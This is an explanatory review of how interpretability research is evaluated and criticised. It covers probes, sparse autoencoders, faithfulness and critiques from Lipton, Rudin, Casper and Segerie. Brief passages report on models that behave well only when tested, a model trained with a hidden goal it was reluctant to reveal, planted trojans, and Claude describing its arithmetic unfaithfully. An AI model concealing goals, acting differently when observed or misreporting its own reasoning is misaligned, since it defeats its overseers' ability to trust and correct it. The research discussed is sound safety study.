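# Evaluation standards for interpretability research: goals, benchmarks and value

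## What interpretability research studies and how it can be judged

Interpretability research describes an AI model's computation in terms people can understand. It mainly studies neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Some research gives a loan applicant or a doctor reasons for a single output, and some tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. The field grew quickly. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 publications related to the subject from the preceding five years, but little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it.

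### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, governed by numbers called parameters. Engineers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters over a great many examples until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies how the network should solve its task, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never know how it does so. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its chatbot Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes.

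The learned method can differ a lot from a human one. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock) using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Image classifiers may recognise elephants by the texture of their skin more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If the test photographs resemble the training photographs, a classifier that relies on fingers will score well, and its developers will not learn of the shortcut from the score.

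Researchers with full access to a model can record all of its activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce for a given input, and can change those numbers and run the model again. Knowing what the numbers represent is harder. Many neurons, the individual units of the network, are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Early work often assumed that each neuron would respond to only one thing.

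One proposed reason is superposition. Suppose a layer has *d* neurons and the model has to keep track of *m* features, which are properties of the input or of the model's processing that the activations represent. If *m* is much larger than *d*, the features can't each have their own neuron. Each feature can still have its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and the features interfere only a little as long as their directions are close to perpendicular. Every neuron then takes part in many features. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

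### The main kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a picture or set of scores showing which parts of an input supposedly drove an output. For an image classifier, a common method computes how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel and colours the image accordingly. The map marks influential regions but does not show how the network uses them.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, for instance whether a word is a noun. A linear probe computes

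$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a list of learned weights, $b$ a learned constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ can serve as the probability that the property is present. An accurate probe establishes that the information is there. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter.

Steering addresses that matter by intervention. The researcher picks a direction $v$ that seems to correspond to some feature and, while the model runs, replaces the activation $h$ with

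$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the feature. Anthropic's researchers tried this on Claude as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Left alone, the model ended the second line with "rabbit". With the "rabbit" concept subtracted it wrote a line ending in "habit", and with the concept "green" added it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme. The intervention came before the model had begun the line, which is good evidence that the model had settled on the last word in advance.

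Probes require a researcher to name the property of interest beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$, usually a longer one, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $z$. In one common version, training minimises

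$$L = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the summed size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the second penalty stronger. The entries have no names at first, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual way to name them. A language model compares texts that produce a high value of one entry with texts that produce a low value, then proposes what the high-value texts have in common, such as Arabic script or the Byzantine Empire.

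A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. Anthropic's team asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and found that features for Texas were active before it answered. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model evidently used the intermediate step rather than simply recalling a memorised answer. But Anthropic reported that a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort to understand, and that its method captured only a fraction of the computation.

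These explanations have different readers with different needs. Sharkey and colleagues separate research on why a model made one particular decision from research on how it solves a general class of problems. Explainability research gives users or auditors reasons for individual outputs, and saliency maps are among its best-known products. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's internal parts, the algorithms it runs, and its findings go mostly to other researchers. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist studying a large biological data set may have hours or days. A circuit diagram with hundreds of parts would be useless at the bedside even if it were entirely correct.

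### Ground truth, plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers usually cannot check an explanation of a model's behaviour directly by comparing it with the ground truth, an independently known correct answer. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, the true causes of the behaviour are usually unknown.

It is also somewhat unclear which truth an explanation should be judged against. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that make a label correct in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. In the case of the fish, the animal makes the label correct, while the fingers help produce the output. A saliency map that highlighted the fish would look right to almost anyone, but it would hide the model's reliance on the fingers. An evaluator needs to know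 what the model depends on, which is hard to measure with natural data. Measuring how much the fingers contribute means removing them, but a photograph with the fingers painted out is unlike anything in the training set, so any change in the output may be a reaction to the retouching.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. For example, Claude gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its own mental arithmetic. Anthropic found that the model adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one of which approximates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

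An error of this kind matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in such a case. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge cautious.

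They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A survey in which participants score explanations for quality therefore measures plausibility, whatever its designers intended, and so does comparing explanations with human notes on which words should matter. Newer tools make it more tempting to judge faithfulness by inspection. A natural-language autoencoder, for example, turns an activation into an ordinary English description, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description of a model "deciding to soften bad news" can be highly plausible and still unfaithful.

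That paper calls for a check that could refute the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues give an example. Given a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), Google's open model Gemma-3-27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. An AI agent investigating the error suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused it, in which case neutral names should prevent it. Changing the names to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. If the error had persisted, that would have counted against the explanation. The experiment supports a claim about which part of the prompt matters, but it doesn't show how the network processes the names internally. Karvonen and colleagues consider many of even their tested explanations likely to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured results of the edits as ground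 truth.

An explanation that passes one such test may still be unfaithful in other cases. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is nearly always possible to find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to label explanations as strictly faithful or unfaithful. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, so that users can judge for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to rely on.

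### Three levels of evaluation

Faithfulness and usefulness to people are different things to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by whether people take part and how closely the task resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, experimenters should measure how well doctors diagnose it using the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by humans are an important baseline that a new method has to beat. This kind of evaluation directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is expensive because specialists' time is scarce and the experiments are hard to design well.

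Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task, so that lay people can stand in for specialists. In one such test, forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, including its mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues use a related test in which an AI agent, instead of a person, predicts whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

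Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of human subjects. A researcher might show that a new method yields a sparser model, one that uses fewer input features, assuming that sparser models are easier to understand. Such scores are easy to compute and repeat, but they are useful only if someone has already shown, in experiments with people, that the measure correlates with understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the question of which formal measures suit which real applications.

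### What the explanations are for

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems, such as those for sorting postal codes or avoiding aircraft collisions, need no explanation, either because errors have no serious consequences or because long study and use have justified confidence in the system. They argue that explanations are needed when designers cannot write down everything they want from a system, and so cannot test for all of it.

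Researchers name several goals for interpretability. One is debugging, where a developer wants to find the cause of a fault such as Gemma's and remove it. Another is well-placed trust, since a user who relies on a system needs some sense of when an output is likely to be wrong. A third is scientific understanding. Networks can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided, and Sharkey and colleagues hope that the networks' internal representations contain knowledge that scientists could extract.

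Detecting deception has become a central goal in AI safety. Barez and colleagues note that a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Its activations might reveal the difference. Anthropic's researchers examined a version of Claude that they had trained to pursue a hidden goal, and found features related to that goal even though the model was reluctant to reveal it when asked. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) would also use interpretability to predict failures, provided that the underlying claims are falsifiable and reproducible.

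Legal duties impose different requirements. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data was used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. The EU's AI Act gives a related right to people adversely affected by certain high-risk systems. Under *Article 86*, as set out by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision.

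Success at one of these goals does not carry over to the others, which is partly why the computer scientist Zachary Lipton objected to treating them as a single aim. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that displays a heat map over the words of a text, supposedly marking those that mattered to the model. The system actually highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and reject more of the wrong ones. The system therefore helps users make decisions, and it could do very well in an application-grounded experiment with real users. But it is useless for debugging, because random punctuation marks give a developer no information about why the model made a mistake. A milder version of this could arise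 unintentionally, since users' results will improve whenever explanations tend to look more convincing for correct answers than for wrong ones.

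## The view that the field lacks agreed goals and tests

Since at least 2016, critics have complained that interpretability researchers do not agree on what they are trying to achieve or how to tell whether they have achieved it. Some doubt that interpretability is a coherent aim at all. Others accept the aim but object to how researchers test their methods. Several critics work on interpretability themselves, and most want to reform the field rather than close it down.

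### One word for several goals

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reviewed the literature to see whether researchers shared an unwritten definition, and concluded that the term was ill-defined and that claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character".

Even a single motive for interpretability, such as trust, can mean several things. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, then good accuracy figures should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation could provide that without serving any other purpose. It could also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model does little harm if it fails only where people also fail, but a model that fails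 on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor.

"Transparent" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure provably reaches a unique solution. Linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, can be hard to interpret despite their reputation, because nobody can keep thousands of weights in mind and individual weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

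Lipton did find a common reason people ask for interpretability, which is that a test score leaves out something they care about. One model that predicted pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate for the hospital data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. Lipton made the fairly modest demand that anyone who claims interpretability specify a definition, and that anyone who offers after-the-fact explanations state an objective and show that the explanations meet it.

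Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think the concepts are less confused than this suggests. They argue that four familiar accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they apply to any other scientific phenomenon, and they blame the confusion on people using words such as "explainability" in several senses. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that networks can be explained at all, but it does not help much with Lipton's complaint about individual papers, because a reader who can't tell which sense a paper uses can't tell what would count as a test.

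The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in 2020 and questioned whether interpretability should be a requirement for AI systems. Pedeferri (2021) describes two main arguments from Krishnan's paper, *Against Interpretability*. The first is that it is unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. Explaining what caused an output does not justify it, just as describing how a person's neurons fired does not give their reasons. The second is that interpretability is only a means to ends such as fairness and reliability, and that treating it as the goal draws attention away from other means. For instance, a regulator worried about discrimination in lending could compare approval rates between groups without knowing anything about the model's internals.

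That argument is strong where researchers can measure the goal directly, but weaker for harmful behaviour that appears only on inputs no tester thinks to try. In those cases, researchers look inside the model because they cannot measure the behaviour directly. Krishnan does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Replacing opaque models instead of explaining them

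In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to read. Much explainability research builds a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

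An imitation can also reproduce the outputs while using different inputs. Courts in the United States use a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation of it could depend on race even if COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The journalists had described a pattern in the scores but had not shown how COMPAS computes them.

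For this task Rudin offers a replacement that a learning algorithm found in the data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that these three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Long questionnaires also invite clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, independently of one another, the share of questionnaires with at least one mistake is

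$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable results helped far more, because they exposed false assumptions and data faults that the team could then correct.

The claim that explanations must be wrong would probably also rule out explanations that scientists accept. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, reports the reply that idealised scientific models such as the ideal gas law also simplify, yet still provide genuine explanations. But physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, while people who receive an explanation of an opaque model usually don't know when that explanation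 does.

The choice is harder when the opaque model really is better. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of readable models in medicine, describes two hypothetical models, one that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests from five measurements and another that detects 85% from hundreds of variables that nobody can fully interpret. Refusing to use the second could lead to preventable deaths. The paper's first answer is that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable alternatives. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each application, and it doesn't help a hospital that must choose now between two existing models.

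Rudin's advice applies less widely now that large language models have spread. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data in which each column has a plain meaning, such as age or number of offences, and nobody knows how to build a readable replacement for a chatbot. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that after-the-fact methods are often the only tools available for such models. The case for simple models in bail and credit decisions is unaffected.

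### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos, both then at Facebook AI Research, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that researchers relied too much on intuition and too seldom made claims that an experiment could prove false. Attractive pictures made this worse, because a striking image makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful.

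They illustrate the problem with a claim about neurons that respond mainly to one property, such as curves. Suppose a researcher says these neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions. No result could refute this, since "foundation" has no definite meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is a little better, but a few might turn up by chance. Predicting that removing them will lower the network's accuracy is better still. In the strongest version, the researcher predicts that removing curve neurons will harm accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The researcher also tests a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons. If that is right, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

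Experiments of this sort had already cast doubt on some popular ideas. One well-known study found a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, but when other researchers later removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. But in another study of language models, removing neurons selective for linguistic properties did more harm than removing less selective ones. A small effect from removing one neuron is also hard to interpret, because other neurons in the network may do the same job.

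Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised networks during training for having neurons that responded much more to some categories of image than to others. The networks generally performed about as well without such neurons, and some performed better. This is stronger evidence that the neurons are unnecessary, but it does not show what they do in networks trained without the penalty.

Later research has taken up part of this criticism. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features as directions across many neurons, which is close to what Leavitt and Morcos recommended. Appealing but untested interpretations remain a problem, because a researcher can name a direction just as quickly as a neuron.

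### Casper's three standards of evaluation

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, made the most detailed case against the field's methods in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts from 2023. Casper noted that one database listed 5,199 interpretability papers, and argued that this work had produced few tools engineers wanted to use. Since there is usually no ground truth to compare interpretations with, Casper proposed judging them by whether they are useful.

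Evaluation by intuition is inadequate by that standard, because the researcher treats a hypothesis as a conclusion once a result seems to make sense. Some researchers have formalised this approach by scoring explanations for "persuadability", or how satisfying people find them. Casper expects such scores to steer the field towards methods that explain simple mechanisms, since people grasp those easily, and away from the difficult cases that matter for safety.

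Quantitative results don't solve the problem if researchers choose their own measures, because they can pick ones that make their method look good, and readers can't compare results across papers. Some researchers test a method on the same quantity they trained it to optimise. Readers learn little from this unless that quantity is exactly what they care about. Casper admitted to relying on weak proxies in an earlier paper.

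An example about a single neuron shows what Casper wants instead. A researcher generates a picture that strongly activates the neuron, thinks it looks like a dog, and announces a "dog neuron", which is so far only a guess. The researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This tests the guess, but only weakly, because a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Finally, the researcher removes the neuron. The network can no longer classify dogs, even in images unlike its training data, but performs as well as before on everything else. The researcher has now used the interpretation to make a precise change to the model.

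To see how often papers reached this standard, Casper looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in the title. There were four:

- One estimated how much individual training examples influenced a model that generates images. Its authors checked that the method rated examples as influential on themselves, showed that influential examples looked similar to the test image, and reported a slight ability to spot unusual images.
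- One introduced a logical language for describing models. Its only experiments measured how long a computer took to check statements about decision trees.
- One sped up an image model by skipping redundant parts of the picture, and presented maps of the remaining parts as explanations. The authors considered their maps "obviously" better than others, and Casper did not find this obvious.
- One trained networks to produce cleaner saliency maps and scored them numerically, but compared the method only with a random baseline and did not connect the scores to any practical use.

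Casper concluded that none of the four papers evaluated its method by connecting it to something of practical value. This is a very small sample, judged by one person. Casper also acknowledged that the logic paper had theoretical aims, and that papers can be interesting without meeting an engineer's standard. Still, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a broader survey of research on the causes of network behaviour, reports that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundations.

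Casper wanted benchmarks that measure whether a tool helps people or automated systems do one of three things:

1. Predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input. This includes finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that a particular trigger sets off.
2. Control the model by guiding edits to it.
3. Replace the model, or part of it, with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program.

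Casper and colleagues had built a benchmark of the first kind, using planted trojans.

Casper also asked researchers not to give a method extra credit for being difficult or intellectually interesting if an easy one works as well. He asked readers to imagine hearing that mechanistic researchers had used circuits to control an image generator, remove neurons responsible for biases and rediscover trojans. Researchers using other methods had already done all of these things, so a reader who would be amazed by the news is holding mechanistic work to a lower standard.

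### The charges against mechanistic work

Casper criticised mechanistic interpretability, as AI safety researchers practised it, for cherry-picking, using toy tasks, scaling poorly and lacking useful tools.

**Cherry-picking.** A large network contains so many neurons and possible circuits that someone who searches long enough will find a few that seem to have a clear interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. At a 5% false-positive rate, 10,000 comparisons with no real effect will produce about 500 apparent discoveries.

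Casper's main example was feature visualisation, in which a computer generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The images in influential papers by Chris Olah and colleagues were easy to describe, but randomly chosen ones from similar networks were much harder to describe. Olah's team had checked some of their images against real photographs that activated the same neuron. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't use the photographs instead, especially since an experiment had found that people predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from generated images.

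A reader replied that Olah's team had already answered this. Two neurons can respond to similar photographs for different reasons, and a generated image may show which aspect of the photographs each one responds to. Casper accepted that the images are a useful supplement to photographs but still thought that testing them on practical tasks would have made a stronger case. Feature visualisation remains a reasonable way to suggest hypotheses, but the exchange doesn't justify showing only the clearest examples. *Dead Salmons* suggests that false positives were still a concern almost three years later.

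**Toy tasks.** Mechanistic researchers had mostly explained how networks perform tasks that a person could program in a few lines, such as modular addition. Casper thought this gave them an unrealistic advantage, since engineers use neural networks for problems nobody knows how to program.

One study did use a real language model, GPT-2 small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go shopping together, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The researchers found a circuit that seemed to list the names, discard any that appeared twice and output the one left over, which is Mary. Casper then tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the rule gives Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answered Charlie. The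 circuit may well explain how the model handles the sentences the researchers studied, but not its general ability to work out who receives something.

Anthropic's later work on rhyming and two-step questions in Claude has weakened this criticism as it applies to models, because Claude is a commercial system rather than a toy model. The criticism still applies to the tasks, because they were short and the researchers chose them.

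Casper argued that mechanistic work scales poorly because the hard part is coming up with a good hypothesis about what the network is doing. Human experts had been doing this by hand, which is feasible only for simple tasks. Casper said that automating this step was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

One reader thought full automation was too strict a requirement, and that human labour was acceptable as long as it grew much more slowly than the network. If it grew with the logarithm of the network's size, for instance, doubling the network would add only a fixed amount of work.

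Interpretability research has made real progress. Language models now name the features in sparse autoencoders, and AI agents can propose explanations of a model's mistakes and test them. But Anthropic's researchers still needed hours to trace even a short prompt through Claude. Some leading researchers have also lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now saw the field as one useful tool among many.

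Casper found it disappointing that such a central part of AI safety research had not produced tools that could compete with existing ones on real problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a similar complaint with examples. In 2013 two researchers used a new method for explaining image classifiers to design a classifier that beat the best existing results. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next, led to better versions of a rival type of model. These cases show that interpretability can improve the design of AI systems, but they are weaker evidence against Casper, who was mainly asking for tools that find and fix dangerous faults.

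Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve, then returned to the subject in *EIS XIII* (2024) after the paper came out. Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said it had fallen short of expectations, and began to worry that the company's approach was more about "safety washing", or looking responsible, than practical safety. One reader objected that finding out whether the method worked on larger models was important in itself. That seems fair, and a disappointing paper is weak evidence about a company's motives. Experiments that compare these methods with simpler ones could test the underlying complaint about usefulness.

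### Casper's defence of exploratory work

Casper saw a place for studying toy models and trying out new concepts, writing that engineers do exploratory work all the time. Casper also praised the studies of curve detection and modular addition for leaving little room for doubt about how those networks worked. The objection was that exploration made up most of mechanistic research. Casper wanted researchers to be open about when they were exploring and to explain how the work might plausibly lead to something practical.

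In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Casper gave three reasons for giving more weight to applications. Powerful AI might arrive soon, and people would then need working tools quickly. Safety researchers already did plenty of basic science, so an additional researcher would do more good in applied work. Practical tests also show more clearly whether the field is making progress.

The third reason is the most persuasive, because it does not depend on one's views about timelines or how other researchers spend their time. But new methods often start out worse than established ones, so a field that dropped every method that did worse in its first comparison would lose some good ideas. Casper told Filan that there was no theoretical reason why basic science could not eventually prove useful, but that it had made no particularly remarkable progress since about 2017. He also called the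 field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers did not yet fully know what they were looking for.

### Definitions before new methods

In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, mostly to record what the authors claimed to have done. When the team answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the model on 22.

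In the survey, 77% of papers mainly contributed new methods. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, and another 11% included a study with users. But 56% claimed to test faithfulness, so it would be wrong to say that most researchers now rely on intuition alone. The survey counted these claims without checking whether the tests were any good. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another, which leaves its users unsure whether it is faithful.

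They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen gave ease of use as a reason for choosing a method, while 10 cited rigorous research. Yet 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. This counts against the idea that the methods are useless in practice, though people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, and people can find an incorrect explanation helpful.

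The paper proposes a checklist under which authors should define their goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, describe a real application, and evaluate the method with people in the setting where they would use it. Counterfactual explanations are one of the better examples because they have a definite aim, which is to find the smallest change to an input that would change the output. A rejected borrower might learn that a slightly higher income would have led to approval. Even then, an explanation can be faithful but useless, for example when the change it identifies is a lower age, which the applicant can't act on.

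One objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, so explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions improved and scores on shared tests rose. Explainability has no comparable measure of progress, so trial and error may add to the confusion. This reply is convincing for methods that promise to help a doctor or a loan officer, because someone can measure whether they do. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding, and they do not ask anyone to stop developing new methods.

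## The view that other safety research deserves priority

Better standards would satisfy many of the field's critics, but some think that safety researchers should spend less effort on interpretability however rigorous it becomes. They often argue both that interpretability cannot do what AI safety needs from it and that an additional researcher or dollar would reduce risk more elsewhere. These claims need different evidence, because the second could be true even if interpretability works.

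### Hendrycks's ranking of research areas

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a research agenda with four areas, which were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety" (which includes using AI to defend against cyberattacks). Interpretability was not one of them. Hendrycks explained that the team had avoided a broad call for it and chosen specific transparency problems that were more tractable and neglected. The omission was partly a matter of labels, because the agenda still includes work on tools to inspect models, including ways to predict a model's capabilities from its parameters alone, and much mechanistic research would fit that description.

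*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post that Hendrycks co-wrote, rates twelve areas from one to three for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on them) and tractability (how readily work leads to progress). Five of them show the pattern:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Trojan detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
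| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Transparency was the only area to receive the lowest rating for both neglectedness and tractability. According to the post, understanding models would make them far more controllable. But many funders already supported the work, including the US military research agency DARPA with tens of millions of dollars. Researchers had also missed their own goals, such as finding behaviour that someone else had implanted in a model. If this is right, an additional researcher will probably achieve more in another area.

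The ratings are rough judgements, and the tractability rating is out of date because Anthropic's researchers have since found features related to the hidden goal they had trained into Claude. The neglectedness rating depends on what counts as part of the field. The post dismisses nearly all work on saliency maps as bad, and a field crowded with bad work may still have too few people doing good work.

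The post also suggests that anyone worried about deception or trojans should work directly on detecting them. This is good advice where researchers have examples to learn from. But the post concedes that real hidden behaviour may look very different from planted trojans, in which case a detector built on planted examples could miss it.

### Segerie's objection that there is no clear end point

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, examined 20 ways Neel Nanda had suggested interpretability might make AI safer and rejected most of them. Segerie had taught the subject at AI safety bootcamps and regretted steering so many newcomers into it. He argues that safety research should lead to a state of knowledge that would make AI safer, that nobody has described a convincing one for interpretability, and that simpler methods would serve most of the proposed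 purposes better.

One proposed end point is "enumerative safety", which means listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie thinks this is doomed because the worrying properties are broad abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), rather than single features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. Situational awareness probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the location and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. A system could also deceive people through the way its parts interact, even if every part looked harmless.

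Few people defend enumerative safety against this objection. Nanda himself was fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it might require explaining 99.9% of a model. But one reader who agreed that the idea was "dumb" still planned to do interpretability research, because the objection rules out only one use of it.

Segerie also considers full reverse engineering. If researchers could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code, they would have a system at least as powerful and easier to improve, which he thinks is too dangerous. If they produced only a summary saying that the model can write code and hack, they could have learned the same from ordinary tests. His argument omits summaries of why a model behaves as it does, which tests of its abilities do not provide.

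Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered by proposing more modest uses for interpretability. Two AI systems in a debate could challenge each other's internal reasoning as well as stated arguments. Testers could find which considerations a model's decision depends on and design inputs that exploit them. After an accident, investigators could work out whether the model had been deceptive or had merely lacked a fact. Shah admitted it was unclear how much the first use would add to ordinary cross-examination. Still, researchers can test each use separately, and none requires a complete account of the model.

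The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected the demand for an end point, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie replied that this "proves too much", because it would justify any line of research. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments. That is a reasonable defence of interpretability as a science, but it doesn't show how much of a limited safety budget the field should get.

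### Preventing deception instead of detecting it

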